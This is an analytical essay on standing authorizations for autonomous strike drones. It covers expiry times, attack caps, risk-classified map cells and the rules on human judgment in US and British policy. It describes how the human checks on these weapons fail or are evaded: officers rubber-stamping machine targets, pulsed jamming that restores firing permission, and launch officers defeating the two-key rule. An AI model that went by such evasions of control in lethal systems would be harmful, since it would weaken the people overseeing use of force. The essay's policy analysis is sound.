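| At the start of each hour, for that hour's five targets | 8 | 0.4 |
| At 10:00, for all forty | 1 | 3.1 |
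| At 10:00 the day before, for all forty | 1 | 17 |

An expiry time lets the lock limit how long drones can act on one authorization. If each authorization lapses after an hour, the drones stop unless the commander signs again. Expiry also works when the enemy is jamming the radio, because a drone with a working clock stops without receiving a message. An open-ended authorization lasts until the commander can get a cancellation through.

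The lock can't make anyone look at new imagery before signing again. If an officer renews the list every hour out of habit, the drones attack as many changed targets as they would with a single signature at 10:00. If software renews it for him, the expiry time protects only against a lost link.

### Counting the attacks

An authorization without a cap on attacks can release a great deal of force before it expires. If the targeting software starts to misidentify vehicles at 10:05 and attacks one every minute, it could make 475 attacks before the authorization expires at 18:00. A cap of forty attacks would stop it after forty minutes, and a cap of five would stop it after five minutes.

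A cap can also limit drift, because with a cap of five the commander reviews the series after five attacks instead of forty. He still has to compare each batch with his original instruction. If he compares it only with the previous batch, eight batches can drift as far from that instruction as forty attacks under one authorization.

Counting attacks is harder for a group of drones than for one. If the ten drones all receive an authorization for forty attacks and each counts only its own attacks, together they can make 400. They could share a running total by radio, but jamming would interrupt the updates. Designers could instead allot four attacks to each drone in advance, which needs no radio link. A drone that finds a fifth launcher would then have to leave it alone, even if the other nine had found nothing.

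### The military case for signing once

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, calls the requirement that a human approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead". Such approval needs a communications link, time to decide and an operator with enough attention for the decision. Carey argues the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces describes a zone about 25 km deep on each side of the front where movement is close to suicidal. Jamming there routinely cuts the link between operator and drone, so the operator's role often ends when the drone locks on to a target, hundreds of metres before impact.

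Carey accepts that approval still works in some places, such as with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so can't be jammed, but he objects to making it the main safeguard. An officer who approves machine-generated targets in seconds, he writes, often ends up "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He calls a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions worse than none. That seems too strong, since even a hurried approver stops some wrong attacks, but he is right that the signature can make the review look more careful than it was.

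The Cipher Brief's opinion piece on Ukraine also describes a shortage of people. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and frontline units have 50% to 60% of their authorized strength. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. At four minutes each, reviewing them all would take 800 hours, or the full working week of twenty officers. Humans still validate the targets Avengers proposes, and many of the 12,000 never become strike requests, but the software can find targets much faster than people can examine them.

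Air defence offers the clearest case for a standing authorization. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones without waiting for a human to approve each intercept. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers 3 km in a minute, and if twenty arrive together, an operator with that minute to respond has three seconds for each. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for every intercept in such an attack can cause more deaths, civilian as well as military, than it prevents. It would require approval of individual attacks only for slower decisions with higher stakes.

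### Limits loaded before launch

Carey wants commanders to decide while they still have time to think. They would divide the battlefield into cells, classify each by risk, and limit how much a machine may do there during a fixed period. Each system would also have a certified rating for each kind of task. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone with the right rating could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, a drone would need a higher rating to do this, and any drone without one would need direct human control.

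The drone carries the map and a clock, so even without a link it can change its behaviour when it crosses a boundary, and drop to its most restrictive mode when a period ends. It stays in that mode until somebody loads a new designation. Its navigation becomes less accurate when it loses satellite signals, and Carey would refuse autonomous operation in any cell too small for the resulting error. Armies already use "kill boxes", areas that they open to attack for set periods, so the idea extends an existing practice. Investigators would also have the name of the person who classified the cell and the time he did it.

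Jamming also raises the question of when a drone should regain permissions it has lost. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli assumes that the rules for engagement are preapproved and argues that a weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails, and regain it slowly. Otherwise an enemy could jam the weapon in pulses and choose the moments when it may fire.

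Suppose that under jamming a sensor gives a falsely clean reading in one second out of ten, at random. A weapon that regains full permission after one clean second will almost certainly do so within a minute, since 1 − 0.9^60 is 99.8%. If it needs ten clean seconds in a row, the chance in that minute is at most about 5 in a billion. But an enemy who controls the jammer can produce ten clean seconds on purpose, so in addition to a wait, Oktenli suggests requiring independent corroboration or fresh input from an operator, depending on the mission.

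One proposal would tie each recovered permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation fix or the version of the AI model changes before the weapon fires, the authorization token becomes invalid. This is stricter than an expiry time, which leaves the token valid for a fixed number of minutes even if the facts change. But the weapon can only detect changes that its sensors and software register, so a family entering a building unobserved would not invalidate the token.

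### What the machine chooses inside the limits

Critics of standing authorizations object that a human signs the limits while a machine chooses which people and objects to target within those limits. As with a translator's limited key, the lock can't verify whether the machine chooses well.

Suppose the sector contains 40 launchers and 400 trucks. The drones' software recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 2% of trucks for launchers. It will mark 38 launchers and 8 trucks as targets, so about 7 of the 40 attacks will hit trucks. Now suppose people start to flee a nearby town and the number of trucks rises to 4,000. With the same accuracy, the software will mark 80 trucks along with the 38 launchers, and about 27 of the 40 attacks will hit trucks. The locks accept the same authorization and record 40 valid attacks in both cases.

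A commander who had to approve each attack might have noticed the traffic. Carey's map addresses the same danger by tying the drone's freedom to who else is in the area, but this protects the refugees only if somebody reclassifies the cells when they arrive. A sector 40 km wide and 25 km deep contains 1,000 cells of one square kilometre. If an officer spends four minutes on each cell and the review is repeated every hour, the sector needs 67 officers working at all times, the same number needed to approve 1,000 strikes an hour at that pace. Larger cells or longer periods would reduce the work, but the limits would be cruder and the information older. Carey acknowledges that the real work is getting the designations right as the battle moves. He would welcome maps drafted by software, as long as humans decide on them, but an officer who approves hundreds of machine-drafted cells may review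 them no better than he would have reviewed the targets.

Still, map designation gives an officer more time than hurried approval does. He can study a cell hours before a battle with maps, local knowledge and a lawyer's advice, which he can't do for a truck that appeared thirty seconds ago. The approach is much less suitable at the edge of a town than on empty ground or open sea, where few bystanders could enter the area.

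An authorization limited to a small area can still leave a machine to choose what to hit. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, a New York Times investigation found that human operators had directed the drone to the station and that the drone had then used AI to select a target there, probably propane tanks. The operators, not the software, chose a civilian site. But even an authorization limited to the station would have left the drone to choose between the tanks, the pumps and the people beside them.

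### The launch code of eight zeros

A weapon must work whenever a legitimate commander orders it to, and never otherwise. Each extra check makes an unauthorized attack less likely, but also makes it more likely that a genuine order won't be carried out. That risk, which is older than AI, is why broad authorizations appeal to commanders. The best-known story about this tension concerns the Minuteman missile.

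Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, claimed that the code for launching the missiles was 00000000 until 1977. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. As Bellovin pointed out in 2004, that code belonged to the missile's use control system, not a PAL, so the story is not evidence that anyone left the warheads' own locks open.

Bellovin was not particularly surprised by Blair's claim, because the Pentagon was very worried that a malfunction in the locks or procedures would prevent a launch. More than twenty years later, in *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) still accepted Blair's account and wrote that real codes came into use after Blair alerted Congress. Bellovin's view of what the generals would have wanted makes the story plausible but doesn't settle it, because it isn't a record of the code they set.

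In the same note, Bellovin writes that the coded switches on missiles in the United States were meant to restrain American launch officers, though he denies that this was the purpose of PALs. Before the switches were added, the main technical barrier was a pair of keys, several metres apart, that two officers had to turn within a few seconds of each other. From what he had read, every launch officer worked out how to turn both keys alone, by fastening a spoon to one and pulling it with a string while turning the other.

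If all the crews knew that the code was eight zeros, any of them could have opened the switch. Such a code amounts to a standing authorization for every crew, with no expiry time or target, and leaves only the keys and the string as obstacles.

A drone brigade could end up in the same position without anyone removing a lock. If hour-long authorizations keep expiring during attacks because of jamming, the commander may start signing them for a month, without a cap. Designers should therefore choose limits that units can work within in combat, because a strict limit that units evade protects less than a looser one that they keep. Designers can also be more cautious than the generals who controlled the Minuteman. A nuclear deterrent may fail if the enemy doubts that it will work, whereas a force usually loses only one attack when a drone rejects a genuine order. An interceptor defending a city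 is an exception, because rejecting a genuine order may let a bomb through.

### What American rules require

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not say what level is appropriate. Weapons must complete engagements within a period and an area that match what commanders and operators intend. If they can't, they must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

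The directive's definitions do distinguish between narrow and broad authorizations. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The brigade commander's drones count as semi-autonomous if he lists forty launchers, but as autonomous if he authorizes attacks on any launcher in the sector, because they then select the targets themselves.

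Under the directive, autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The officials approve a type of weapon for a kind of use, not individual attacks.

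The directive does not require a coded human release for each attack. It calls for protection against tampering and against interference by unauthorized parties, which an arming lock could partly provide. Safety rules for a particular weapon, or the rules of engagement for an operation, could still require a code for every attack.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which fits poorly with software that issues orders under its own key. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective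 action as needed. A force could meet that standard by watching its drones and stopping them after a bad attack, without approving any attack beforehand.

Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* still described it as forthcoming in the week of the deadline. No new version was publicly known by early December 2026, although the Pentagon may have issued one without publicity. Nobody outside the government can therefore say whether it will tighten or loosen the rule on human judgment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, the directive could cover AI staff systems that it now leaves out.

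Congress may act first. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop a system, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang lists no requirement that a human release each conventional attack. The House passed a more limited version in July, but the full Senate had not taken up its bill by 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes a compromise.

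Supervision matters more as authorizations get broader, because it is the only human check left after the signature. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. But a commander who authorizes a month of attacks would need to know whether anyone will continuously monitor the system.

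### The British debate

British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". This is an argument about speed and competition, similar to the one Torges expects to persuade governments. It doesn't show that dropping the requirement would make attacks more accurate or closer to what commanders want.

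The published British wording could permit broad authorizations. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes a Ministry of Defence rule of November 2024 that calls for "appropriate human oversight", and a wider policy that promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Neither phrase requires a human to select each target, so much depends on how the ministry interprets them.

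The British armed forces minister has argued that there "must be a human in the loop" and also that it must be possible to take the human out "when required", which Carey calls a contradiction. A standing authorization would let the minister claim both, because a human signs it and the weapons then attack without further human involvement. If the ministry relaxes its rule, it will have to say how long an authorization lasts and how many attacks it covers.
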